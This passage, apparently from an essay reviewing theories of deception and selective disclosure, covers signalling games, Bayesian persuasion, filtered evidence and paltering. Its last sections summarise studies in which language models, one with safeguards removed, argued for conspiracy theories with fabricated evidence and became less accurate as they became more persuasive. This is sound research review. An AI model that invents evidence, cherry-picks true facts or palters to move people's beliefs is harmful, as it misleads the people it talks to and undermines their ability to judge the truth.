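The same problem arises if the careful adviser who misreads a repair record also earns a commission. The adviser profits from calling a bad machine reliable, and the customer loses, but the commission may not have influenced the mistake. A gain gives the sender a possible motive, but we need the goal term to tell whether that motive affected the message.

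### Deception that helps the listener

The requirement that the listener lose is even less secure. Skyrms himself thought that little depended on it, and according to *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019), he suggested calling deception "strong" when the listener loses and "weak" otherwise. Fallis and Lewis drop the requirement. People tell white lies to spare each other embarrassment, and the listener's loss doesn't explain why a sender misleads.

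Artiga and Paternotte also drop the requirement that the sender gain. They cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which some participants told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. They couldn't find a real animal example of deception that helps the listener, so they used hypothetical ones.

Birch gives a real example. Adult pied babblers, birds of the southern African savannah, give a "purr call" when they feed their nestlings, who learn to associate it with food. Once the young have left the nest, adults also give the call without food in the minutes after a predator alarm. The call exploits the learned association to draw the fledglings towards the adult and away from the predator, which may save their lives.

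On Birch's account, this kind of exploitation is the essence of deception. A message is deceptive when the listener responds as it does because that response is beneficial in some other situation, which the message makes more probable from the listener's standpoint. The message must also be part of a sender's strategy that has persisted partly because of that response. Fledglings approach a purring adult because doing so usually gets them fed, so the call after an alarm qualifies as deceptive. The shared message in Skyrms's game doesn't seem to, because the male's payoff at the beach is 8 with either type of female.

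If legitimacy depends only on who gains, the babbler's call is legitimate. That seems fine for fledglings, which can't yet respond properly to an alarm, but it is much harder to accept for a competent adult. An adviser who lies to steer a customer towards the better machine has to judge which machine is better for the customer, and the lie keeps the customer from noticing if that judgment is wrong.

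### One channel with two sets of costs

Martínez has a deeper objection to judging individual messages by who gains from them. He treats the sender and the listener as joint managers of a channel from states of the world to the listener's acts. The sender encodes the state in a message, and the listener decodes the message into an act. Any one message is only part of their code, and both care about how well the whole code works.

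The rate-distortion function, which gives the fewest bits needed to keep average losses below a chosen level, normally assumes a single measure of loss. Martínez uses two, adapting an idea of the information theorist Richard Blahut about data that must serve two users with different needs. He converts each party's payoffs into costs between 0 and 1:

cost = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

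The function then gives the smallest mutual information between states and acts at which the sender's average loss can stay below one limit and the listener's below another.

In Skyrms's game, when terrestrial and amphibious females share a message, the average cost is 0 for the female and 0.133 for the male. This is the best arrangement for the female, who sends the message. In another stable arrangement, which is best for the male, terrestrial females send one message and he goes to dry land, while the other two types share a second message and he goes to the water. He always gets 10, so his cost is 0, while hers is 0.533. She can't do better by switching messages, because no message will bring him to the beach and a false one would get her nothing.

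Both codes transmit 0.92 bits, the entropy of an event with probability 1/3, because each separates one type from the other two. No attainable pair of costs in this game requires more information, so the males' trouble in the first arrangement is not that the females transmit too little.

Martínez adds that listeners can also manipulate, by refusing to act. In the arrangement that is best for males, they never go to the beach, and the females are worse off as a result. He concludes that either the males manipulate the females in this arrangement or nobody manipulates anybody in either arrangement. The two cases are alike in their payoffs but differ in how they affect beliefs. The males' refusal doesn't keep the females from knowing anything, whereas the females' shared message keeps the males from learning something they would like to know. A theory of legitimate influence on beliefs can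 therefore treat the two cases differently.

### A fair compromise that counts as deceptive

A line of compromises lies between the two stable arrangements, and along it neither side can gain without a loss to the other. Which compromise is fairest is debatable. Martínez considers three candidates: the midpoint, where the cost is 0.267 for females and 0.067 for males; the point where both costs are 0.107; and the point closest to zero cost for both, where the cost is 0.017 for females and 0.130 for males. By the last standard, the females' favourite arrangement is almost exactly fair, since it raises the males' cost only from 0.130 to 0.133. Anyone who wants to condemn messages for serving one side too well must first choose a standard of fairness.

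At the midpoint, each side gives up half the difference between its best and worst arrangements on the line. In Martínez's version, terrestrial females meet the male on the beach 70% of the time and on dry land otherwise. Amphibious females meet him on the beach 30% of the time and in the water otherwise, and aquatic females always meet him in the water. The females can achieve this with three messages, one for each place.

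Suppose an amphibious female sends the "beach" message. The male's probability for her true type falls from 33% to 30%. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's test she has deceived him, even though they could have designed the code together to be as fair as possible. This compromise also fails on the accuracy view, because both the log score and the Brier score get worse.

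Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation. But he also points out that any such pattern of states and acts can arise when the sender always reveals the state and the listener does the mixing. The female would always disclose her type, and the male would go to the beach with a terrestrial female 70% of the time, even though he knows dry land would suit him better. Every payoff is the same as before, but no message misinforms him.

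The two versions differ in what the male believes. His beliefs carry 1.58 bits about the female's type when she discloses it, but only 0.74 bits when she does the mixing. He makes the same concession in both versions, but he knows when he is making it only if she discloses her type. So Martínez is right that the division of gains can't separate a fair bargain from deception, but that is a reason to look at beliefs too. Neither version is self-enforcing, however, because a terrestrial female would do better to send "beach" every time, and a male who knows he is meeting one would do better to insist on dry land.

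### Whose question the message answers

The two stable arrangements are also a problem for the information view. I(W;B) is 0.92 bits in both, but only one gives the males everything they need. Martínez writes that "information is not a neutral commodity", because getting some things right matters more than getting others right, and how much each matters differs between the parties.

The difference appears if W is a narrower question. A male does best in the water with either an amphibious or an aquatic female, so he only needs to know whether the female is terrestrial. But a female wants him to know whether she is aquatic, because that determines whether she prefers the water or the beach.

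| Arrangement | Bits about the female's type | Bits about whether she is terrestrial | Bits about whether she is aquatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for females | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Best for males | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The females' favourite code fully answers their own question but leaves most of the males' question open. Counting bits about the female's type can't show this difference. Choosing the right W requires knowing what the listener has at stake, so the information view depends to this extent on the interests view. The choice is harder when a sender has many listeners, since one customer may care about a machine's reliability and another about its noise.

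The goal term needs less revision. A female whose payoffs matched the male's would have no reason to use the same message for terrestrial and amphibious females, so the shared message depends on the sender's goal. But a test that requires a goal term of zero would also reject the compromise in which the females do the mixing, even if the males had agreed to it. Such an informed agreement seems a good reason to make an exception. Poker players similarly accept, when they join a game, that the others will bluff.

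### Reflecting the facts and controlling decisions

Davis, in *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'*, accepts much of Martínez's analysis and points out an uncomfortable consequence. When protective equipment is scarce in a pandemic, a public health agency might advise people against buying filtered masks because panic-buying would leave too few for doctors, who need them more. The advice is dishonest as a statement about how to avoid disease, but it may work very well as part of a channel from states to acts. The analysis of channels doesn't distinguish statements from commands, so it gives no reason to object.

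The interests view doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on whether one counts the listener's interests as an individual or as a member of the public. A person who goes without a mask and falls ill has been harmed by the advice, but may also benefit from a hospital whose doctors are still healthy.

Davis agrees with Martínez that senders with different interests will be strategic about what to reveal and which states to group under one message. But he thinks we can still distinguish descriptions shaped to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from "maps optimized to control other agents' decisions". In the information view's terms, the first kind depends on W and the second on G. The distinction applies to true messages too. "Terrestrial or amphibious" is an accurate description, but the females chose its boundary to bring the male to the beach.

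Some readers of Davis's post thought the model was at fault. One suggested that, because people recognise lying and punish it, a theory of lying would need many players who meet repeatedly. Another pointed out that the agency would lose credibility, and with it some influence over what people do later in the same pandemic or in a future one. On this account, people condemn lying because it leads listeners to stop cooperating, which usually leaves everyone worse off in the long run. This explains why lying is often a bad policy, but it gives no reason to object when an agency is sure its lie will never be discovered.

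A more useful refinement is to define a deceiver relative to how most senders use a code. If most use it in a way that helps listeners who take messages at face value, a deceiver is someone whose messages make that habit fail, whether the deceiver's advice does good or harm overall. The philosopher Gregory McWhirter similarly defines deception partly as a departure from the average sender's use of a message. Fallis and Lewis object that a sender can depart from the average by being more informative. Suppose a message usually leaves a listener with probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 for three states, and an unusual sender never uses it in the third. That sender "misuses" the message but tells the listener more. The first definition avoids this objection, because a listener who took the unusual sender at face value would do no worse than usual.

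It still needs a mostly honest population, so it is of little use where every sender distorts the truth in the same way. Where most senders are honest, listeners who can't pick out the deceivers must accept being misled, spend resources checking who is honest, or trust everyone less. If they trust everyone less, even honest senders become less able to inform them.

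## True messages chosen for their effect: what the theory shows

A sender can influence people in objectionable ways through *selective disclosure*, which means sending only true messages but choosing them for their effect on the listener. For example, an adviser who knows twenty facts about a vacuum cleaner might mention only the five favorable ones. Selective disclosure is easiest to condemn when the listener doesn't know about the selection, but a sender can also gain from it when the listener knows exactly what the sender is doing.

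### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why he chose it.

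An investigation that always found the truth would get 30% of defendants convicted. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees this result thinks guilt is exactly 50% likely, so she convicts. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. She convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

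No investigation could get more than 60 of every 100 defendants convicted. If the judge reasons correctly, her beliefs about guilt must average out to her starting belief of 30%. If she convicts a fraction *p* of defendants, and is at least 50% confident each time, then 0.5*p* can't exceed 0.3, so *p* can't exceed 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging rule is the only limit on the prosecutor, because for any set of beliefs with the right average, there is an investigation that produces it. His best investigation leaves her exactly 50% confident of guilt when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits.

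The judge does learn something. Her uncertainty about a defendant starts at

H(W) = −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.881 bits

Afterwards she has 1 bit of uncertainty about each of 60% of the defendants and none about the rest, an average of 0.6 bits. The investigation has therefore transmitted 0.281 of the initial 0.881 bits. She is also calibrated, since half of the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty.

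Yet her decisions are no better. Without the investigation, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With it, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is again 70. She now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones, and she regards these errors as equally bad. The information has no value for her decision because it changes her verdict only when it leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

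The investigation could still be valuable when combined with other evidence. Suppose a witness the prosecutor did not anticipate is right 60% of the time. Without the investigation, an accusation from this witness would raise the probability of guilt only from 30% to 39%, and the judge would still acquit everyone. With the investigation, she can follow the witness in the 60 doubtful cases and decide 76% of all cases correctly.

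A stricter judge would also learn more. If she convicts only at 90% confidence, the prosecutor can get at most a third of defendants convicted, and his best investigation transmits 0.725 bits. Then 3 defendants in 100 are wrongly convicted, instead of 30. But by her own standards she is still no better off than if she had acquitted everyone, because he gives her just enough evidence to convict.

The sender doesn't have to be selfish for this to happen. Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, describe a consultant who wants a company to build a factory only if it is sustainable, while the company cares only about profit. Without advice, the company would abandon the project, which is the right decision for its profits 60% of the time. The consultant's best study raises her chance of getting the decision she wants from 35% to 95%, while the company is still right 60%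 of the time. If the company wrongly assumes that profit and sustainability are unrelated, she has to tell it more about profit to persuade it, and the company is right 64% of the time. With other starting probabilities, the same mistake would harm the company.

### What the four views say about the prosecutor

On the sender's-belief view, the prosecutor does nothing wrong. He starts with the same beliefs as the judge, reports everything he finds, and expects the truth to surprise her less as a result. His reports also pass on the accuracy view on average, because they improve both the log score and the Brier score. They fail on that view only in the 30 cases where the defendant is innocent but the result points to guilt, which lowers the judge's probability for the truth from 70% to 50%.

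On the interests view, the answer depends on the comparison, because the judge loses nothing compared with no investigation but a lot compared with a thorough one. Anyone who holds this view also has to decide whether to count the innocent defendants, who are neither senders nor listeners.

The information view treats whether the prosecutor informs the judge separately from whether his goal affects the result. He does inform her, because I(W;B) rises by 0.281 bits. But the result depends on his goal, since a prosecutor who wanted correct verdicts would have run the thorough investigation. If half of all prosecutors wanted convictions and half wanted correct verdicts, the goal term I(G;M | W) would be 0.18 bits. Computed for the judge's beliefs instead of the message, it would be 0.48 bits, because when the defendant is guilty, a fair prosecutor's report makes her certain of it, while a report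 from one who wants convictions leaves her at 50%. The information view is therefore the only one of the four that identifies what seems wrong here, which is that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

### Why silence can give a sender away

The prosecutor has to report what he finds, but most senders can keep quiet. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that keeping quiet may not help them. Suppose a machine's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and its seller has a certificate that states it. The seller can show or withhold the certificate but can't forge it. He wants the customer to think as highly of the machine as possible.

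If no seller showed a certificate, customers would assume an average quality of 50. Every seller with a score above 50 would then gain by showing it. Once they did, customers would take a missing certificate to mean a score below 50 and would assume 25. Sellers with scores above 25 would then show theirs, customers would lower their estimate again, and so on until only the worst seller had nothing to gain by showing a certificate. Customers would therefore learn every seller's quality, although no law requires disclosure and every seller is trying to look good.

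The argument depends on the customer knowing that the seller has a certificate, knowing what the seller wants, and being sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news. The table shows what happens in this example when one of these conditions fails.

| Situation | Certificates withheld | Customer's estimate after silence | True average after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | Only the worst | 0 | 0 |
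| Nine sellers in ten have a certificate | Scores below 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Half of sellers have a certificate | Scores below 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Half of sellers want a low estimate | Half of all certificates | 50 | 50 |
| Customer reads nothing into silence | Scores below 50 | 50 | 25 |

When some sellers have no certificate, those with bad scores can hide among them. Call the share of sellers with a certificate *q*, and measure quality from 0 to 1. A seller whose score is exactly at the cutoff *t* gains nothing by showing it, so *t* must equal the average quality of the machines whose sellers are silent:

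t = [½(1 − q) + ½qt²] / [(1 − q) + qt]

For *q* = ½, this gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers who have no certificate lose out because others hide theirs: customers value their machines at 41, though these are worth 50 on average.

If the customer doesn't know the seller's motive, silence is harder to interpret. A salesman who earns more on another model may want this one to look bad. Suppose half of the sellers are like this. Those who want a high estimate then hide scores below 50, those who want a low one hide scores above 50, and the customer learns nothing about quality from silence. Requiring sellers to reveal their commissions may not help buyers. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, analyses a seller who uses disclosure to steer buyers from less profitable goods to more profitable ones. If buyers can see how profitable each good is, the seller loses this reason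 to disclose, and may disclose so much less that the buyers end up worse off.

The customer is wrong on average only in the last row of the table. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A sceptical customer would wonder why the salesman chose that chart, while a trusting one would treat it as though it were the only chart he could have shown.

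Even when all three conditions hold, the disclosure argument implies only that the sender will reveal what he already knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor would get the same convictions if he could conceal his results, as long as the judge knew which investigation he had run and could verify whatever he reported. She would treat a missing result as a sign of innocence, so he would have to reveal it. But her scepticism can't make him run a better investigation.

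### Filtered evidence

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but may leave others out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are in fact more likely to have one. If the listener ignores this selection and treats each such fact as ordinary evidence, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make the listener believe almost anything.

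The solution is to treat the sender's choice as part of the evidence. The listener should ask how likely this sender would be to say these words if the box held a diamond, and how likely if it didn't. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem, where what you should infer from an empty room depends on the host's rule for opening doors. You choose the first of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens the second to show an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room, you should switch to the third door. If he always opens the second door, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when you have chosen the prize, you should stay.

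*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* considers a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they would have reported those three flips however they landed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If they report all the heads and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

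A listener who knows how a sender selects facts can correct for the selection, so a sender who admits to cherry-picking does less harm than one who cherry-picks while seeming impartial. Comparing several senders also helps if only one of them is biased. It helps less when they all face the same social pressure, because they tend to leave out the same facts.

The listener can also learn from the arguer's silence. In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky explained that the listener's confidence should rise as the arguer lists points in the box's favour, then fall sharply when he says "Therefore", because this means he has no more points to make. A commenter pointed out that this works only if the listener knows who is paying the arguer, since the owner of the other box might have hired him to argue badly on purpose.

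The arguer's conclusion, like the commission-taker's praise, shows only who paid for it, as *The Bottom Line* points out. But the blue stamp is still evidence about the diamond, so a listener who dismisses the whole case as biased would lose that information.

### A propagandist who shares only real studies

In 1954, a research committee set up by the US tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used a model to test whether such a campaign could work if every study in it were genuine.

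In their model, an old treatment succeeds half the time and a new one slightly more often. Scientists don't know which is better. Those who favour the new one test it and share their results, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers hear from some of the scientists, and also from a propagandist who sees every study but passes on only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one. For many settings of the model, the scientists correctly agree that the new treatment is better, while the policy makers become almost certain that it is worse.

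For example, suppose 20 scientists each test the new treatment on 10 patients, and it succeeds 55% of the time. The average study gives 0.29 bits of evidence in its favour. But in 26% of studies, fewer than five patients recover, and these studies give an average of 0.88 bits of evidence against it. The propagandist therefore has about five misleading studies to share in each round, which together give 4.6 bits of evidence against the treatment. A policy maker would need to hear directly from 16 of the 20 scientists for their evidence to outweigh this.

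If each study had 100 patients, only 13% would point the wrong way, and hearing from two scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend funding a few large studies rather than many small ones. Adding more small studies can make matters worse, because it gives the propagandist more to choose from while each policy maker still hears from the same number of scientists. Part of the effect comes from policy makers counting a study twice when they receive it from both its author and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the overall pattern remained.

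These policy makers follow Bayes' rule, but they treat the propagandist's studies as though nobody had selected them. Suppose one of them starts with even odds and receives five studies, three with four recoveries and two with three. Taken at face value, these studies shift the odds to about 17 to 1 against the new treatment. But a policy maker who knew that there were 20 studies, and that the propagandist shares every unfavourable one, would realise that the other 15 had at least five recoveries each. If the new treatment were worse, about ten of the 20 should have been unfavourable. So the same five studies should shift the odds to about 24 to 1 in favour.

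The propagandist fails on all four views. The selection depends on the propagandist's goal, and the policy makers end up further from the truth and worse off because they choose the worse treatment. The propagandist also fails on the sender's-belief view if they know what the scientists know, because the surprise criterion applies to true messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms listeners, those listeners may not be fully rational. In this model, the harm comes from the policy makers' mistaken belief about how the studies were chosen.

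### More knowledge and a worse choice

True information can also harm a listener when someone has cherry-picked the subject but not the results. Suppose you are choosing between two investments. You expect the first to return 1 and the second to return 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. You are too optimistic about both, since the first returns 1/2 on average and the second 2/3, but you rank them correctly and would choose the second.

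Someone now shows you a large, representative set of results for the second investment. Your estimate of its return becomes almost exactly right, at 2/3. But you have learned nothing about the first investment, which you still expect to return 1, so you switch to it and lose 1/6 on average. If the sender showed you these results to make you switch, that looks like manipulation, even though the results were true and representative.

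As with the firefly's flash, whether you are closer to the truth depends on the question. Your estimates of how much each investment returns have improved, but the probability you give to the right answer about which one is better has fallen from 76% to 37%. On the accuracy view, we can therefore condemn the sender, but only if we measure accuracy on the choice you face. A sceptical listener would also want to know why the sender has shown nothing about the first investment.

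### Judging the selection rule

The information view might deal with selective disclosure by scoring the sender's whole rule for choosing what to say. This improves on checking whether each message is true, since the propagandist's studies would all pass that check, but it can give high scores to the wrong senders.

In the coin example, a reporter who always gives the results of the same three flips transmits 0.22 bits about which way the coin is biased. A reporter who mentions every head and no tails transmits 0.54 bits, because anyone who knows the rule can work out all ten flips. But a listener who thinks the reported flips are a fair sample will typically be about 90% sure that the coin favours heads even when it favours tails, because a coin that favours tails still produces 3.3 heads in ten flips on average. I(W;B) remains 0.54 bits for this listener, whose confidence rises and falls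 with the number of heads.

Scoring the rule by the accuracy of the actual listener's resulting beliefs would identify this cherry-picker and the propagandist, but not the prosecutor. The judge knows the prosecutor's rule, reads every result correctly and ends up with more accurate beliefs, so the investigation gets a positive score. A thorough investigation would score higher, but a low score would not distinguish the prosecutor from a sender who gathers little information because research is expensive.

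### Requiring the selection not to depend on the goal

The information view also requires a goal term of zero, which here means that the sender's selection must not depend on what the sender wants. The prosecutor, the propagandist and the person who showed you only one investment all fail this requirement, but so do good teachers.

Suppose a pupil is about to go foraging, and a teacher has time to describe only one mushroom. The teacher knows the pupil might eat a certain brown one, so she explains whether it is poisonous. A teacher who wanted to encourage the pupil's painting would have described a prettier mushroom instead. If teachers are equally likely to have either aim, and the brown mushroom is equally likely to be poisonous or safe, the pupil's belief about it carries one bit of information about the teacher's goal, because the pupil is certain after hearing the first teacher and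 at 50% after hearing the second. The goal term is as high as it was for the promoter, who praised every product that paid a commission, even though the first teacher did what a teacher should.

Senders have to choose which truths to tell, because time and attention are limited. *Attention to Entropic Communication* shows mathematically that a sender who wants to help should be most precise about the situations in which the listener's decision needs the most accuracy, and can ignore those in which the decision makes no difference. Helpful selection has to depend on the goal of helping this particular listener.

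Self-interested selection can be helpful too. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each person. It finds that both the senders and the people they address can benefit, depending on how much the senders compete, whether people are wary of the data collection, and whether firms can also personalise their prices. A strict ban on self-interested selection would also rule out the beneficial cases.

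A selection can also meet the requirement and still serve listeners badly. Weatherall and colleagues replaced their propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study on each side in every round. This journalist has no stake in either treatment, so the goal term is zero. But policy makers who relied on the journalist never did better than those who saw two studies picked at random, and often did much worse. They still approached the truth, because studies that favour the better treatment tend to be stronger, but much more slowly.

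A more promising test is to compare the sender's selection with the one a sender with the same evidence and opportunities would make if it wanted the listener to decide well. The teacher passes this test, but the prosecutor fails because he could have run the thorough investigation, and the journalist fails without trying to manipulate anyone. A firm passes to the extent that what it selects out of self-interest matches what its customer needs to know. But someone has to decide what the listener needs, and a sender that decides this may be wrong or may assume that the listener's interests match its own.

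This test is also too strict for some senders who openly take sides. A defence lawyer who mentions only the evidence that favours the client is not trying to help the judge decide well. But when a prosecutor argues the other side, almost every relevant fact is one that either the prosecutor or the defence lawyer has a reason to mention, and the judge can learn nearly as much as from a single impartial inquirer. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* notes that this works less well when a question has more than two sides. This arrangement also requires each side to be able to find the evidence that the other would prefer to leave out.

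## Experiments with true but selected information

A listener can correct for selective disclosure by treating silence as bad news and by asking why the sender chose these facts. In experiments, many people do too little of either. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a game in which a sender knows something the listener doesn't and can either disclose it or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. The disclosure argument implies that withholding shouldn't help senders, but many listeners weren't suspicious enough of silence.

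How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected listeners to react, and on average their expectations were right. Listeners acted on the beliefs they stated, so their mistake was in what they believed about silence. They read too little into it, though more than the customer who reads nothing into a missing certificate. Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among listeners who had not had repeated feedback, and most people buying a vacuum cleaner haven't had it either. The accuracy view's guarantee is little help to them, because it says that a listener never loses on average only if the listener is calibrated.

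Saying something true but incomplete can work better than saying nothing. In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) ran three experiments with 3,615 people, using a game in which the state was either red or blue. The sender earned more if the listener chose red, while the listener earned more by choosing correctly. When the state was blue, each sender had to choose between the truth and one form of deception: a direct lie, a partial truth, a claim not to know, or silence. Outside the game, a manager who knows that the board has already refused an employee's promotion might tell a partial truth by saying only that the board will discuss promotions at its next meeting.

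Direct lies persuaded listeners most often, but partial truths persuaded them more often than silence or feigned ignorance did. Listeners thought senders were equally likely to deceive them in all four versions of the game, so differences in expected honesty don't explain these results. Listeners seem to have taken each message at face value. Senders deceived less often when they could do so only by lying directly than when they could do so only with a partial truth, although they thought a lie was, if anything, more likely to work.

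### Paltering in a negotiation

Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead *paltering*. In *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016), 80 students each negotiated the sale of a piece of land, face to face, with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The students had instructions to ask whether the buyer would develop the land commercially. Every buyer planned to, but some admitted this, some lied, and some paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

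| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after sellers learned the plan (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The study found no statistically significant differences between the palter and the lie, but with only 80 sellers in three groups, it could have missed a moderate one. Before they learned the plan, sellers trusted the palterers as much as they trusted the honest buyers.

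The goal term provides a way to compare paltering with lying. Suppose half of all buyers with commercial plans admit them and the other half, who want a low price, palter. The seller's belief about the plan then carries 0.60 bits of information about which kind of buyer the seller met. If the second half lie instead, it carries 0.70 bits. Replacing false statements with true ones therefore removes only about a seventh of the goal's influence on belief.

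The accuracy view has more trouble with this case, because the sellers already knew that the buyer's firm built housing. The palter mostly repeated this, and sellers might have believed much the same if the buyer had said nothing. If so, the palter moved them no further from the truth, so it didn't mislead them by Fallis and Lewis's test. It did mislead them by Sobel's test, since the buyer could have told the truth and sellers would have believed it. Rogers and colleagues didn't ask sellers what they believed before the buyer answered, so their results don't show which description fits.

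People who want to mislead also seem more comfortable paltering than lying. In another of Rogers and colleagues' experiments, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. They could admit the problems, with a 30% chance of a sale, or choose an alternative. When the alternative was to say truthfully that the car had started the week before in freezing weather, with a 60% chance of a sale, 71% chose it. When the alternative was a lie, 55% chose it, even though it offered an 80% chance of a sale. A rule that forbids only false statements may therefore lead some senders to mislead in a way they find more comfortable.

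One of the paper's co-authors, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the paper's data, three of her co-authors say she did not help collect the data for these experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. The three say she was involved in a survey in which 52% of 184 executives reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations, so that figure calls for more caution.

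### More claims and less accuracy

A language model can select facts that favour almost any position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group. Simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

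Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the prompting and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Training for persuasion had the same effect on Wei and colleagues' prosecutors.

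Hackenburg and colleagues call these conversations "information-dense", but counting the claims in a message does not measure how many bits it carries about the world. The researchers had told each model which side to take, so the side it took gave the listener no information about which side was right. Their accuracy scores apply to the models' claims, not to the opinions people ended up with, because political questions often have no correct answer to compare those opinions with.

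### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Questions about conspiracy theories usually have a correct answer, so researchers can test whether a conversation moved people towards it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. To take part, people had to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and rated their confidence again.

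An automated fact-checker with web access scored the models' claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The accuracy columns below give the average scores. The fact-checker also rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true. In Studies 1 and 2 the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, while in Study 3 the instructions were to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

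| Study and model | Participants | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Accuracy, arguing for | Accuracy, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 65.0 | 77.2 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

In the first two studies, the model raised people's belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it. Arguing for the truth was more effective only in producing very large changes. In Study 1, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards rejecting it, while 7% of those who heard the case in favour moved that far the other way. There was no control group that had an unrelated conversation, but earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

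Participants gave little sign of noticing which models were misleading them. In Study 1 they rated the strength of the arguments for a theory at 4.1 out of 5 and the arguments against at 3.8, and considered the two models about equally unbiased. One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails (supposed chemicals in aircraft trails) to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after another conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. On average, such corrections left participants in Study 1 about 6 points less confident than they had been at the start. But the corrections worked by rebutting false claims, and there are few of these to rebut when an advocate sticks to the truth.

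The instruction to be accurate in Study 3 reduced the model's ability to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds, without significantly weakening its arguments against them. This was partly because the model didn't try to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model complied, its influence was still 64% of what standard GPT-4o had achieved when free to invent evidence.

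Costello and colleagues attribute the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points largely to the model's failure to comply, but that seems to explain only about half of it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the 14.8% of conversations where the model didn't comply, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the others to give an overall average rise of 4.6. The rest of the drop came from weaker persuasion when the model did comply.

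The 64% may also overstate how persuasive truthful advocacy can be for a typical false theory. The model probably complied more readily when it could find suggestive true facts, so the remaining conversations may concern theories that are easier to support honestly. Study 3 was exploratory because the researchers hadn't preregistered it separately, although it differed from Study 2 only in the model's instructions.

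### True claims and a false impression

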